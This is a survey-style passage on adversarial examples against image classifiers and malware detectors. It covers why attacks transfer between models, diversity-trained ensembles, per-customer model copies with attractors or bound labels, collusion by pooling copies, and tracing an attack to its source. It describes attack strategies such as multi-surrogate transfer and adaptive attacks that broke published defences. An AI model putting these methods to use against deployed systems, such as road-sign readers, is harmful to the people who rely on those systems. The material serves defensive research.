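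The noise doesn't have to be large enough to protect against an attacker with the weights, so it need not reduce accuracy much. But it only hinders an attacker who searches for an adversarial input on the real system. An attacker with a suitable surrogate can search on that instead, average over as many random draws as necessary, and send the real system only the finished input.

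## Why different models fail on the same inputs

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that separately built models fail on the same adversarial inputs in anywhere from a few percent of cases to almost all, depending on the models and the data. A developer who wants variants with separate weak points needs to know what makes adversarial inputs transfer between models, and whether training can prevent it.

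### Three kinds of diversity

The models in a set can differ in their weights or architectures, in the mistakes they make on ordinary inputs, or in the adversarial inputs that fool them. Only the last kind of difference supports premise 2 of the salting argument, that an input found on one variant seldom works on another. Models can differ in the first two ways and still be fooled by the same adversarial inputs.

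Suppose two classifiers detect cats. Model A adds a score for ears to a score for a faint texture in the fur, and model B adds a score for whiskers to the same texture score. Visible ears or whiskers count +2, hidden ones count −2, the texture of a real cat counts +1, and a positive total means "cat". Model A misses cats whose ears are hidden, because −2 + 1 is negative, and model B misses cats whose whiskers are hidden. If no photograph hides both, the models never both miss a cat in an unaltered photograph. But an attacker who shifts the texture score from +1 to −3 lowers both totals from 3 to −1 on any photograph that shows the ears and whiskers, so the same change makes both models miss the cat, and a person might not notice it.

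Real networks behave similarly. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They built adversarial inputs on each network from 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, then tried them on the other four, which classified between 5% and 39% correctly. A different architecture gave no reliable protection. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the inputs built on VGG-16, compared with 18% and 21% of those built on the two deeper ResNets.

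### Fragile patterns in the data

One explanation is that the models learn the same fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0.$$

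It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A fragile feature is useful but not robust, like the fur texture in the example. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use fragile features wherever they help. Two models trained for the same task will probably learn many of the same ones, and an attack that reverses those features will fool both.

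Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes really contain useful information:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network labels the photograph "cat".
3. Put the result into a new training set under the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

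On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the new network scored 63.3% when the labels in step 1 were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. Normal training gave 95.3%.

The 43.7% result is more convincing. With random labels, the altered photograph might look very slightly more like its new class even in its robust features, and the network could learn from that. Under the fixed rule, altered pictures of dogs are labelled as cats, so a network that relied on visible features would call real dogs cats. The network must therefore have learned to recognize real cats from the faint changes an attack had added to pictures of dogs.

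To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial inputs built on a ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set. Five architectures are a small sample, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite a result by Nakkiran that fits the same explanation. Nakkiran built adversarial changes that don't transfer, and found that a network couldn't learn a good classifier from them. This is mildly encouraging for a defender, because it shows that some weak points are specific to one model.

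The shared weak points help with ordinary accuracy, so a developer who stopped each variant from using some of the fragile features would reduce accuracy and weaken premise 4. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, it would be hard to remove the fragile features without harming the robust ones.

### Gradients and model complexity

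Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approached transfer through the geometry of the loss. An attacker with a surrogate moves the input a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. If the change is small enough for the target's loss $\ell$ to behave like a straight line, that loss rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert \cos\theta,$$

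where $\theta$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. An attack on the target itself has $\cos\theta = 1$. Transfer therefore depends on how steep the target's loss is and how well the two gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker had trained it on a different sample of data. On a very changeable surrogate, the search may end at a peak that no other model has.

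The experiments used handwritten eights and nines and Android apps, some of them malware, with a complex and a simpler version of each kind of classifier. The simpler versions were harder to fool and also made better surrogates. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. So an attacker may not need a large model or much data.

The random forests in these tests show that joint failure depends on the attack as well as on the models. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote, and each forest here had 30 trees. On the digits, the attacker could change almost every pixel a little, which was usually enough to disturb every tree, so the forests were easy to fool. On the apps, the attacker could change at most 30 of 5,000 features. These were unlikely to include features that mattered to all the trees, so the forests were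 much harder to fool.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that most inputs transferred between their ImageNet networks, even though the networks' gradients were almost at right angles, with cosines close to zero. The size of the changes may explain this. Under the formula, if the cosine is 0.1, a change must be ten times as large to have the same effect on the target as on the surrogate. Inputs whose pixels had moved by a root-mean-square average of less than 2 steps out of 255 fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly. The ones that transferred well had moved by about 23. Random noise did much worse, so direction still mattered.

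Gradients also describe a model's behaviour only very close to a given image. Liu, Chen and colleagues mapped the labels that networks gave to images around a picture of an anemone fish, and found that the networks' decision boundaries lay close together. When they moved the picture along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as "orange". Two models can therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients and still fail on the same inputs, so training models to have different gradients may not prevent shared failures.

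### Attacks built on several surrogates

If shared features cause transfer, an attacker should look for inputs that use only shared features. Liu, Chen and colleagues did this by attacking several networks together. Let $J_i(x)$ be the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the wrong label the attacker wants, and let the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The attacker minimizes

$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i J_i(x')\right) + \lambda \, d(x, x'),$$

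where $d$ measures how far the altered image $x'$ is from the original $x$. (They set $\lambda$ to zero in practice and controlled the size of the change through the step size.) A similar formula serves when any wrong label will do. They built inputs on four of the five networks and tested them on the one left out:

| Measure on a network the attacker did not use | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
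|---|---|---|
| Still classified correctly, when any wrong label will do | 5% to 39% | 0% to 6% |
| Given the exact wrong label the attacker chose | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |

The inputs in the first row that were made using four surrogates also needed smaller changes, about 17 steps out of 255 instead of 23. The second row matters more to an attacker who wants a particular outcome, such as getting a stop sign read as a speed limit sign. The attacker's chosen label almost never transferred when the inputs were made using one surrogate, but it often did with four.

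The attack also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data Liu, Chen and colleagues did not know. Clarifai gave unrelated labels to 57% of the targeted images built on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those built on four networks. Using four networks instead of one also raised the share of images given a label close to the chosen one from 2% to 18%.

This is the same idea as averaging over random draws. The four surrogates are a sample of the models that someone might train for the task, and a developer who trains a new variant in the usual way only adds another model to the population that the attacker has sampled.

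However, a change of 17 steps is about twice the usual limit of 8, and attacks transfer less reliably at 8. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and so usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Much of the evidence for many diversity defences nevertheless comes from transfer attacks.

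### How often three models fail together

Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 20% of inputs. If the failures are independent, it fools all three on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of inputs. It fools at least two, and so wins a majority vote, on

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%.$$

The 0.8% figure applies to a system that answers only when all three models agree, and the 10.4% figure applies to one that takes a vote.

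Now suppose that on a share $c$ of inputs the three models behave as one, failing together 20% of the time, and that they fail independently on the rest. The correlation between any two models' failures is then $c$:

| Correlation | Transfer rate between two models | All three fail | Majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
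| 0.75 | 80% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation between the models' failures weakens the unanimity rule most. A correlation of 0.5 makes it 13 times as likely that all the models fail together, while it raises the vote's failure rate by about half. The vote's failure rate rises less because voting gives less protection to begin with: even when failures are completely independent, it only roughly halves the failure rate of a single model.

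A vote can do worse than one model. Suppose a tenth of the inputs fool models A and B only, another tenth A and C only, and another tenth B and C only. Each model fails on 20% of inputs, but the vote fails on 30%. The transfer rate between any two models is 50%. In the table's model, with the same transfer rate, the vote would fail on 14% of inputs. Testing models in pairs, as most papers do, can't distinguish the two cases.

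All these figures describe a fixed collection of inputs. An attacker who can inspect the three models will instead look for a change to each photograph that fools two of them at once. Premise 3 is about this search, and many early tests of diversity training didn't include a thorough search of this kind.

### Training models to have different weak points

Since separately trained networks share so many weak points, several groups tried to train networks together and penalize them for being alike. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalized similar gradients. With $g_a$ as the gradient of network $a$'s loss with respect to the image, their gradient alignment loss (GAL) for $N$ networks is

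$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(g_a, g_b)\right).$$

"Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training" describes a way to train networks so that their loss gradients align less. Training minimizes the networks' average ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the gradient alignment loss (GAL), a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between any two networks' gradients. The paper's tests used $\lambda = 0.5$ and attacked ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with inputs built on a surrogate ensemble. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the most effective of five attacks left the ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL-trained ensemble with 50.0%. Training with GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. The tests didn't include an attacker who had the networks' weights.

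Geometry limits what such a penalty can achieve against that attacker. Suppose five networks vote, their losses are equally steep, and their gradients are all at right angles. A change aimed equally at three of them makes $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, as much progress against each as a change of the same length aimed at that network alone. The attacker can therefore win the vote with a change 1.73 times as long as one that fools a single network. The gradients can point further apart, but the lowest cosine that every pair among five can share is −0.25, and even then 2.45 times the length is enough. This assumes that the losses are linear, but it suggests that different gradients make the attack modestly harder without preventing it.

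In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a training method that lets all the networks in an ensemble agree on the right label but encourages them to disagree about the wrong ones. Given a photograph of a dog, one network might divide its remaining probability among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and a third among bird, deer and horse. An attack that pushes the first network towards "frog" would then have no initial advantage against the others.

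To measure this disagreement, Pang and colleagues remove the right label's score from each network's output, scale what is left to length 1, and make the results the columns of a matrix $M$. The determinant of $M^\top M$ is 1 if the columns are all at right angles and 0 if any two are identical. Training minimizes

$$\sum_k L_k - \alpha H(\bar{F}) - \beta \log \det(M^\top M),$$

where $L_k$ is network $k$'s ordinary loss and $H(\bar{F})$ is the entropy of the averaged output, which is higher when the ensemble is less confident.

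On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, three networks trained this way kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.4% for three trained normally. The entropy term alone gave 43.2%, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't require the explicit diversity term, although Pang and colleagues found that the outputs became more diverse even without it. The penalty is computed only from the networks' scores on unaltered training images, so it doesn't directly constrain how those scores change when an attacker alters the pixels.

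*DVERGE* (2020) trains each network on the others' weak points. The method alters a photograph slightly until network $j$'s internal features resemble those of a different image, then teaches every other network to give the altered photograph $x'_j$ its original label $y$. Network $i$ minimizes

$$\sum_{j \neq i} L\left(f_i(x'_j),\, y\right).$$

This is close to ordinary adversarial training, except that the adversarial inputs come from the network's partners. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, the three-network DVERGE ensemble did better than the two earlier methods:

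| Three networks trained with | No attack | Up to 0.01 per pixel | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 88.3% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 37.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |

Even DVERGE classified almost no adversarial inputs correctly when the perturbations were close to the usual size limit of 0.031, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% accuracy with a single network.

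*TRS* (2021) added a condition that GAL lacked, that the models be smooth. If a network's gradient turns sharply as the input moves, its direction at the original photograph is a poor guide to its direction a few steps away. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's summary of the theory, low transfer requires both different gradients and smooth models. TRS therefore adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one on the cosine similarity between the networks' gradients and one on the length of those gradients. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, TRS kept over 85% accuracy against transferred inputs, while DVERGE kept 20.2%. That limit is extremely large, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn any picture a uniform grey, so the high score is probably partly due to the weakness of transfer attacks.

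### Stronger attacks on diverse ensembles

Tramèr and colleagues attacked ADP using its creators' own code and trained networks. The original tests had used only ten steps of PGD, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had stopped too early. They kept the same limit of 0.01 per pixel:

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
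| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three tries per image | 7% |
| Followed by an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of the fall came from running an ordinary attack properly. Each ADP network made more ordinary mistakes than its normally trained counterpart, but the ADP ensemble made slightly fewer than the normally trained ensemble (6.56% against 6.78%), which suggests that its networks' mistakes overlapped less. This diversity in ordinary errors did not stop an attacker from finding a change that defeated the ensemble on every image tested.

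The same study broke two other ensembles, both at the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. In one, each network learned a different way of sorting the ten classes into two groups, and the system chose the label that best matched all the answers. Its reported accuracy of 57% depended partly on a numerically unstable calculation that spoiled the gradients. An attack that avoided this calculation and used a better loss and several restarts reduced accuracy to below 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a vote among three networks that stored numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD, which cut accuracy to 1.5%. Neither the different learning tasks nor the different precisions gave the networks sufficiently separate weak points.

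Tramèr and colleagues didn't test GAL. The evidence against it comes from papers on later defences, whose creators had an interest in beating it. In *DVERGE*'s tests, GAL's accuracy fell to 0%, and *TRS* reports that both GAL and ADP did much worse under attacks with many steps, while DVERGE and TRS held up. *DVERGE* also found a sign of obfuscated gradients in ADP. With eight networks and input changes of up to 0.02, ADP kept 4.9% accuracy against an attacker with the weights but only 0.4% against one without them. An attacker with the weights can also use a surrogate, so the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial inputs.

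Evaluators can also underestimate an ensemble's weakness by averaging its networks' gradients. *TREND* (2020) showed that one network with a large gradient can dominate the average, so the attack mostly targets that network. Averaging the gradients' directions instead took no more computation and raised the attack's success rate by a factor of up to 1.56. Dbouk and Shanbhag later found a similar flaw in tests of defences that choose a network at random.

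More recent methods rely more openly on adversarial training. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, divide the inputs that fool the whole ensemble among its members for further training, and report gains of up to 17% over existing ensemble defences. They also prove, under several assumptions, that two networks combined make fewer errors than one on pairs of examples that lie close together but belong to different classes. The proof covers difficult examples in the data and doesn't limit what an attacker can find by searching. *CARE* (2024), which tested ensembles in security applications, found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble defence. Its own ensemble, which combines adversarial training with a search for the most robust weighting of the models, resisted adaptive attacks in its tests.

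### A combined defence

Martin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tried to build a strong defence from several weak ones for systems such as face recognition and object detection in the field. In *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*, presented at the military communications conference MILCOM, they describe training an ensemble meant to be diverse, applying random geometric transformations to each input, and randomizing the output decision.

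Martin and colleagues judged the combination of randomization and model diversity ineffective against a white-box attacker, who could bypass the random outputs completely by attacking a surrogate that always gives the same answer to the same input. The models also lacked the diversity the defence needed. The researchers concluded that, against a black-box attacker with an ensemble of surrogates, the defence's effectiveness depends entirely on whether adversarial inputs transfer between the models.

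*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that is scalable, provably sound and robust in practice against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't carry over to kinds of attack left out of training.

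## A different copy of the model for each customer

The defence most like a password salt is to give each customer a different copy of the model and leave that copy unchanged. In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a 2015 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Klein and Peters argued for this defence in malware detection. They demonstrated an attack by someone who owns a copy of a detector but can't inspect its workings. The attacker disguises a malicious program, tests it on that copy, and keeps changing the disguise until the detector lets it through. The attacker can be confident that the model hasn't changed since the test and that every other customer runs the same one.

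Klein and Peters proposed retraining the detector at each site, using the vendor's files plus some of the customer's own. The original detector was trained on 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious files. They made ten new versions, each trained with 1,000 additional local files. These were apparently harmless files that the original had wrongly flagged. On a separate test set, the new versions wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless files on average and missed 3.2% of malicious ones, compared with 2.1% and 3.3% for the original.

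Any two of the new versions shared about 46% of their errors. If that means 46% of the files that either version got wrong, then about 63% of each version's errors also occurred in the other. These were errors on ordinary files, and the same adversarial inputs can fool models that make different errors on ordinary files. Klein and Peters tested malware that beat the original detector against four retrained ones, and concluded that retraining protects against it. But their attacker had practised on the original, whereas an attacker who was a real customer could practise on a retrained copy. They called the idea "better for the herd", but thought that logistics, cost and perceived risk had kept vendors from adopting it.

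### Sellers and buyers

Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem for image classifiers. A seller trains one model and gives each buyer a different copy. A malicious buyer sends images to their own copy, uses the labels it returns to find an adversarial input, and presents that input to a victim's copy. The buyer sees only the labels because the seller runs the model on a server or seals it in tamper-resistant hardware. Zhang and colleagues assume that a buyer can make about a million queries to their own copy but has only one or a few chances against the victim's, as in the road sign example.

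The simplest way to make copies differ is to train each one from scratch with a different random seed. Zhang and colleagues also tried what they call parameter rewriting, which alters a finished model without further training. One kind uses attractors, features added to the model to draw an attacker's search towards weak points that exist only in that copy. The seller adds the scores of a small extra component $R_i$, different for each buyer $i$, to those of the original model $M$:

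$$M_i(x) \propto M(x) + R_i(x).$$

In the better of two versions, called QIM after a watermarking technique, the component compares the image with several random patterns for each label. Each comparison gives a number, and the score depends on how close that number is to the nearest mark on an evenly spaced scale. The score therefore rises and falls repeatedly as the image changes. This adds ripples to the model's smooth scores that are too small to change most confident answers but steep enough to mislead an attacker's search. The other version, called spread spectrum, uses one pattern per label and adds a constant slope instead of ripples.

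The second kind of rewriting binds labels together. Each label's score in the copy is its original score plus a fixed fraction of the score of a randomly assigned partner. With ten labels, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign partners. For CIFAR-10, the fraction was 0.8. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the original model scores it 0.80 for "dog" and 0.20 for "frog" (the copies' scores here are before rescaling):

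| Label | Original model | Copy where frog's partner is dog | Copy where ship's partner is dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Frog | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The first copy labels the input "frog", while the second still correctly labels it "dog". If an attacker stops as soon as the first copy misclassifies the input, the attack fails on the second copy.

### Transfer between copies

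Zhang and colleagues tested the copies on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. They used three attacks that need only the labels the model outputs: the boundary attack, HopSkipJump (HSJ) and GeoDA. The table gives the transfer rate, averaged over many pairs of copies.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: boundary | CIFAR-10: HSJ | CIFAR-10: GeoDA | GTSRB: boundary | GTSRB: HSJ | GTSRB: GeoDA |
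|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Bound labels | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% | 7.9% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Spread spectrum attractors | 40.1% | 47.7% | 39.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| QIM attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Retraining and QIM attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

QIM attractors did better than retraining in five of the six columns, and by a factor of 14 under HSJ on the traffic signs. The other two rewriters mostly did worse than retraining. Spread spectrum attractors failed to stop nearly half of the HSJ inputs on CIFAR-10, probably because a few patterns leave much of the original model's behaviour unchanged.

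Rewriting takes far less computing and storage than retraining. One retrained copy took about 3,800 seconds on a single graphics card and 78 megabytes of storage, so 10,000 customers would need about 440 days of computing and 784 gigabytes. QIM attractors need no training and only 2 kilobytes per copy, or 20 megabytes for all 10,000 customers, though they add 0.4 milliseconds to an answer that otherwise takes 3.5. Binding labels adds almost no overhead. The rewriters lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on the traffic signs, less than on CIFAR-10.

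### Inputs that fool the original model

The low transfer rates depend on the kind of attack. All three attacks search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just past the nearest boundary of the attacker's own copy, which is where the copies differ most. In the example with bound labels, if the attacker kept altering the photograph until the original model scored it 0.55 for "frog" and 0.45 for "dog", both copies would answer "frog".

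The same reasoning applies to attractors. A rewriter must preserve the original model's confident answers to stay accurate on ordinary photographs. It will therefore usually preserve a confident wrong answer too, so an input that makes the original model confidently wrong should fool most of the copies. This is a simple case of the conflict between premise 3 (nobody can easily find an input that works on most variants) and premise 4 (ordinary performance stays intact). Retraining each copy before rewriting it removes the shared original, but separately trained models still share some weaknesses.

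Abdelnabi and Fritz measured how much an attacker gains by aiming for confident errors. They trained three networks separately on adversarial inputs and attacked each with C&W. When the attack only had to cause an error, the other networks classified 74.1% of the altered images correctly. When it had to cause a confident error, the share fell to 8.3%. C&W has no fixed size limit, so the second set of changes was probably larger. Even so, the drop is big enough that transfer rates from attacks that seek the smallest change are a poor guide to what a determined buyer could do.

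Attractors also depend on keeping the weights hidden, which makes the scheme weaker than a true salt. A buyer who extracted the weights from the hardware could separate the extra component from the original model and attack the original directly.

### Buyers who pool their copies

A buyer can also approximate the original model by combining several copies. Zhang and colleagues call this collusion, whether several buyers cooperate or one buys under several names. In their test, the colluders average the outputs of their copies and run DeepFool, another smallest-change attack, on the average. Averaging partly cancels the differences between the copies, so the result is closer to what they have in common. The colluders then keep only the inputs that fool every copy they hold and try them on a copy they don't hold.

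DeepFool needs the model's weights, so this test assumes that the colluders have reconstructed their copies. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a bound on what buyers with only labels could achieve. The attack's success rate rose gradually with the number of pooled copies. Copies with attractors still resisted the attack better than copies the seller had only retrained, but their advantage shrank steadily.

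Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) followed this up in *Adaptive Attractors* and found that the attack success rate against the original attractors rises linearly with the number of copies and would eventually reach 100%. When an attack succeeded, the change in score came mostly from the attractors or mostly from the original model, seldom from both equally. The attractors' share was already smaller with eight copies than with one. In their simulation of the defence, an input that falls in one of the original model's own weak regions works on every copy.

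Their remedy changes the attractors' weight from image to image. The weight is high when the original model is nearly undecided, close to zero when it is moderately confident, and high again when it is very confident. The same collusion attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, up from 94.5% with fixed attractors.

The 15% may not hold against a better attack, for two reasons. For images on which the original model is very confident, the method sets the weight just below the point at which the copy's answer would change, so if the original is confidently wrong, every copy will be wrong too. The method is also meant to keep searches from making progress, and HSJ's success rate on the attacker's own CIFAR-10 copy fell from 97.5% to 44.3%. The copies may still have weak points that a different attack could find, as Athalye and colleagues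 showed for defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Zhang, Fang and Chang tried a second collusion attack, which needs only labels and requires the input to fool every pooled copy at each step. Success grew more slowly than with fixed attractors, but the attack could handle only ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on the traffic signs, too few to show whether success would level off.

### Models trained to be disjoint

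Abdelnabi and Fritz avoid a shared original by training a set of models together. They call the models "adversarially disjoint", meaning that inputs built against one should seldom fool another. For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, training penalizes any rise in model $i$'s loss when the image moves along model $j$'s gradient:

$$\max\left(L_i(x + \epsilon \nabla_x L_j,\, y) - L_i(x, y),\ 0\right).$$

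A second penalty does the same for attacks that move every pixel by a similar amount. A third, used only for the first few passes through the data, pushes the models' gradients apart. For three models, accuracy on inputs built against another model was 21% with the third penalty alone, 85.9% with the first two together, and 96.2% with all three. This agrees with the evidence from ensembles that different gradients don't prevent shared failures. Penalizing transfer directly works much better, at least against attacks like those used in training.

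Abdelnabi and Fritz made sets of three to eight models. Training five models against each other at once was unstable, so for larger sets they picked three models at random for each training step. Accuracy against transferred inputs still declined as the sets grew. It fell from 95.8% with three models to 89.9% with eight under a 20-step PGD attack, and from 89.5% to 79.1% under a C&W attack designed to produce confident errors. They leave open how to train a much larger set, or how to add models to a set without retraining it.

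If the seller hands out six models at random, an attacker who owns one copy has a one-in-six chance of having the same model as a given victim. When the models match, the attack almost always works because the individual models are not robust. Including transfer to the other five models, the 20-step PGD attack succeeded 23.1% of the time, and the C&W attack designed to produce confident errors succeeded 34.7% of the time. Buying more copies raises the odds, since after three random purchases an attacker would on average own the models that 42% of customers use.

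In the test on a set of four models, pooling three copies didn't help the attacker against the fourth. This is an advantage over attractors, but every attack in these tests was built on models from the set. An attacker might do better with an outside surrogate, whose gradients weren't used in the training. It is also suspicious that, with six models, images altered by a single-step attack on one model were easier for the others to classify than unaltered photographs (98.0% accuracy against 93.5%). The attack seems to add information about the right label that the other models pick up, and an attacker who noticed this might find a direction that misleads them instead.

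### One input, many victims

A fixed copy gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting a failed input to it again. But an attacker who targets many customers gets a new try with each copy. A transfer rate of 0.5%, the best that attractors alone achieved on traffic signs, means that an input works on one copy in 200 on average. If 10,000 cars with different copies pass a defaced sign, about 50 will misread it. At the 7.0% rate for retrained copies under the same attack, about 700 will. The tests used small digital images, and physical signs may behave differently. Varying the copies protects a particular driver well, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who is willing to make any car crash.

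### Tracing an attack to its source

Even if some attacks succeed, the seller may be able to find out whose copy produced them. *Sitatapatra* reports that adversarial inputs often revealed which keyed network an attacker had used, and describes a classifier trained on 5,000 such inputs to identify the source. Large, coarse changes to the input were easier to trace than small ones.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, designed copies for this purpose. Their method works as follows:

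1. The seller adds the output of a second network, called a tracer, to each copy's scores. The tracers are all the same network with its outputs in a different order.
2. The tracer reacts strongly to tiny changes in the image, so an attack on the copy tends to exploit the tracer more than the main classifier.
3. An investigator who recovers an adversarial input runs it through every customer's tracer. The one that favours the wrong label over the right one most strongly probably belongs to the source.

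With five copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, this method identified the source of up to 98.0% of inputs, and the tracers lowered ordinary accuracy by about 0.2 points. With ten copies, it identified the source more than 96% of the time. The basic method can make only 90 copies for a ten-class problem. If the innocent copies' scores are independent draws from one distribution, as Fang and colleagues roughly found, then a 96% identification rate with ten copies implies a rate of at least 67% with 90.

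These averages include inputs that fooled only the attacker's copy, which are easy to trace but harm no other customers. Of 1,000 inputs built with HSJ, 108 also worked on other copies, and the method traced 81 of those, or 75%. Of the 342 such inputs built with another attack, it traced 322, or 94%.

Collusion is also a problem here. When an attacker built inputs to fool two copies at once, tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Fang and colleagues restored it to 97.5% by also training a different main classifier for each copy, but this gives up much of the saving over retraining.

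*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) introduced another approach, in which each copy ignores a different random set of pixels. An attacker gains little by changing pixels that the copy ignores, so the unchanged pixels indicate which copy the attacker used. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, extended this to colluders by looking for pixels that two copies both ignore. With ten copies, the method identified a single attacker 91% to 97% of the time. It identified both members of a colluding pair 56% to 85% of the time, depending on the data, model and attack, compared with about 2% for guessing.

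The investigator needs the original image and the number of people who colluded. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 with ten copies to about 50 million with 10,000, so many more innocent pairs could match. Ignoring half the pixels can also reduce the model's accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 by about two points for one network and by ten for another.

More recent work on marking copies mostly concerns customers who leak the model itself. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that colluders can defeat current methods by averaging the weights of their copies, which blurs the identifying marks. Its defence makes the averaged model useless. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that many parties train together, also found that simple marks don't survive collusion, and trained its marks against random averages of the copies. *Plug-and-Play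 Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) marks language models and advises owners to use a larger set of marks as the number of licensees grows. A defence that spoils averaged weights would not stop the collusion attack of Zhang and colleagues, in which colluders leave each copy intact and average only the outputs.

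## Secret keys inside the model and the Gmail file classifier

Salting a model makes what an attacker learns from one copy less useful against the others, but it doesn't make the first search for an adversarial input any harder. A secret key is meant to make that search harder too, because the model's answer depends on a value the attacker doesn't have. Without that value, the attacker can't compute the model's answer to an altered input, or the gradient that would show how to alter it further.

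The usual test for such a design is Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key. The reason is that employees, customers and anyone who takes the product apart can learn the design, which is much harder to replace than a short key.

Applied to models, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows the architecture and the method of applying keys. Attackers usually have similar training data too, so they can draw their own keys and train as many surrogates as their resources allow. A keyed defence has to withstand inputs built on those surrogates, as well as attempts to work out the key or succeed without it.

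### Scrambling the input

Taran and colleagues put a scrambling step, controlled by a secret key, between the image and the classifier. In the version they tested, the key sets a random order for all the image's pixels, and the developer trains the classifier on images rearranged in that order. They assumed a separate key for each classifier, for example one for each self-driving car.

On handwritten digits, C&W attacks that fooled an ordinary classifier nearly every time made the keyed one err on 9% to 15% of pictures. Adding the key raised the error rate on unaltered digits from 1% to 3%. Taran and colleagues seem to have built the attacks on the ordinary classifier, so the results measure how well attacks transfer from a model without the key. They provide little evidence of how the keyed classifier would perform against an attacker who takes the scrambling into account.

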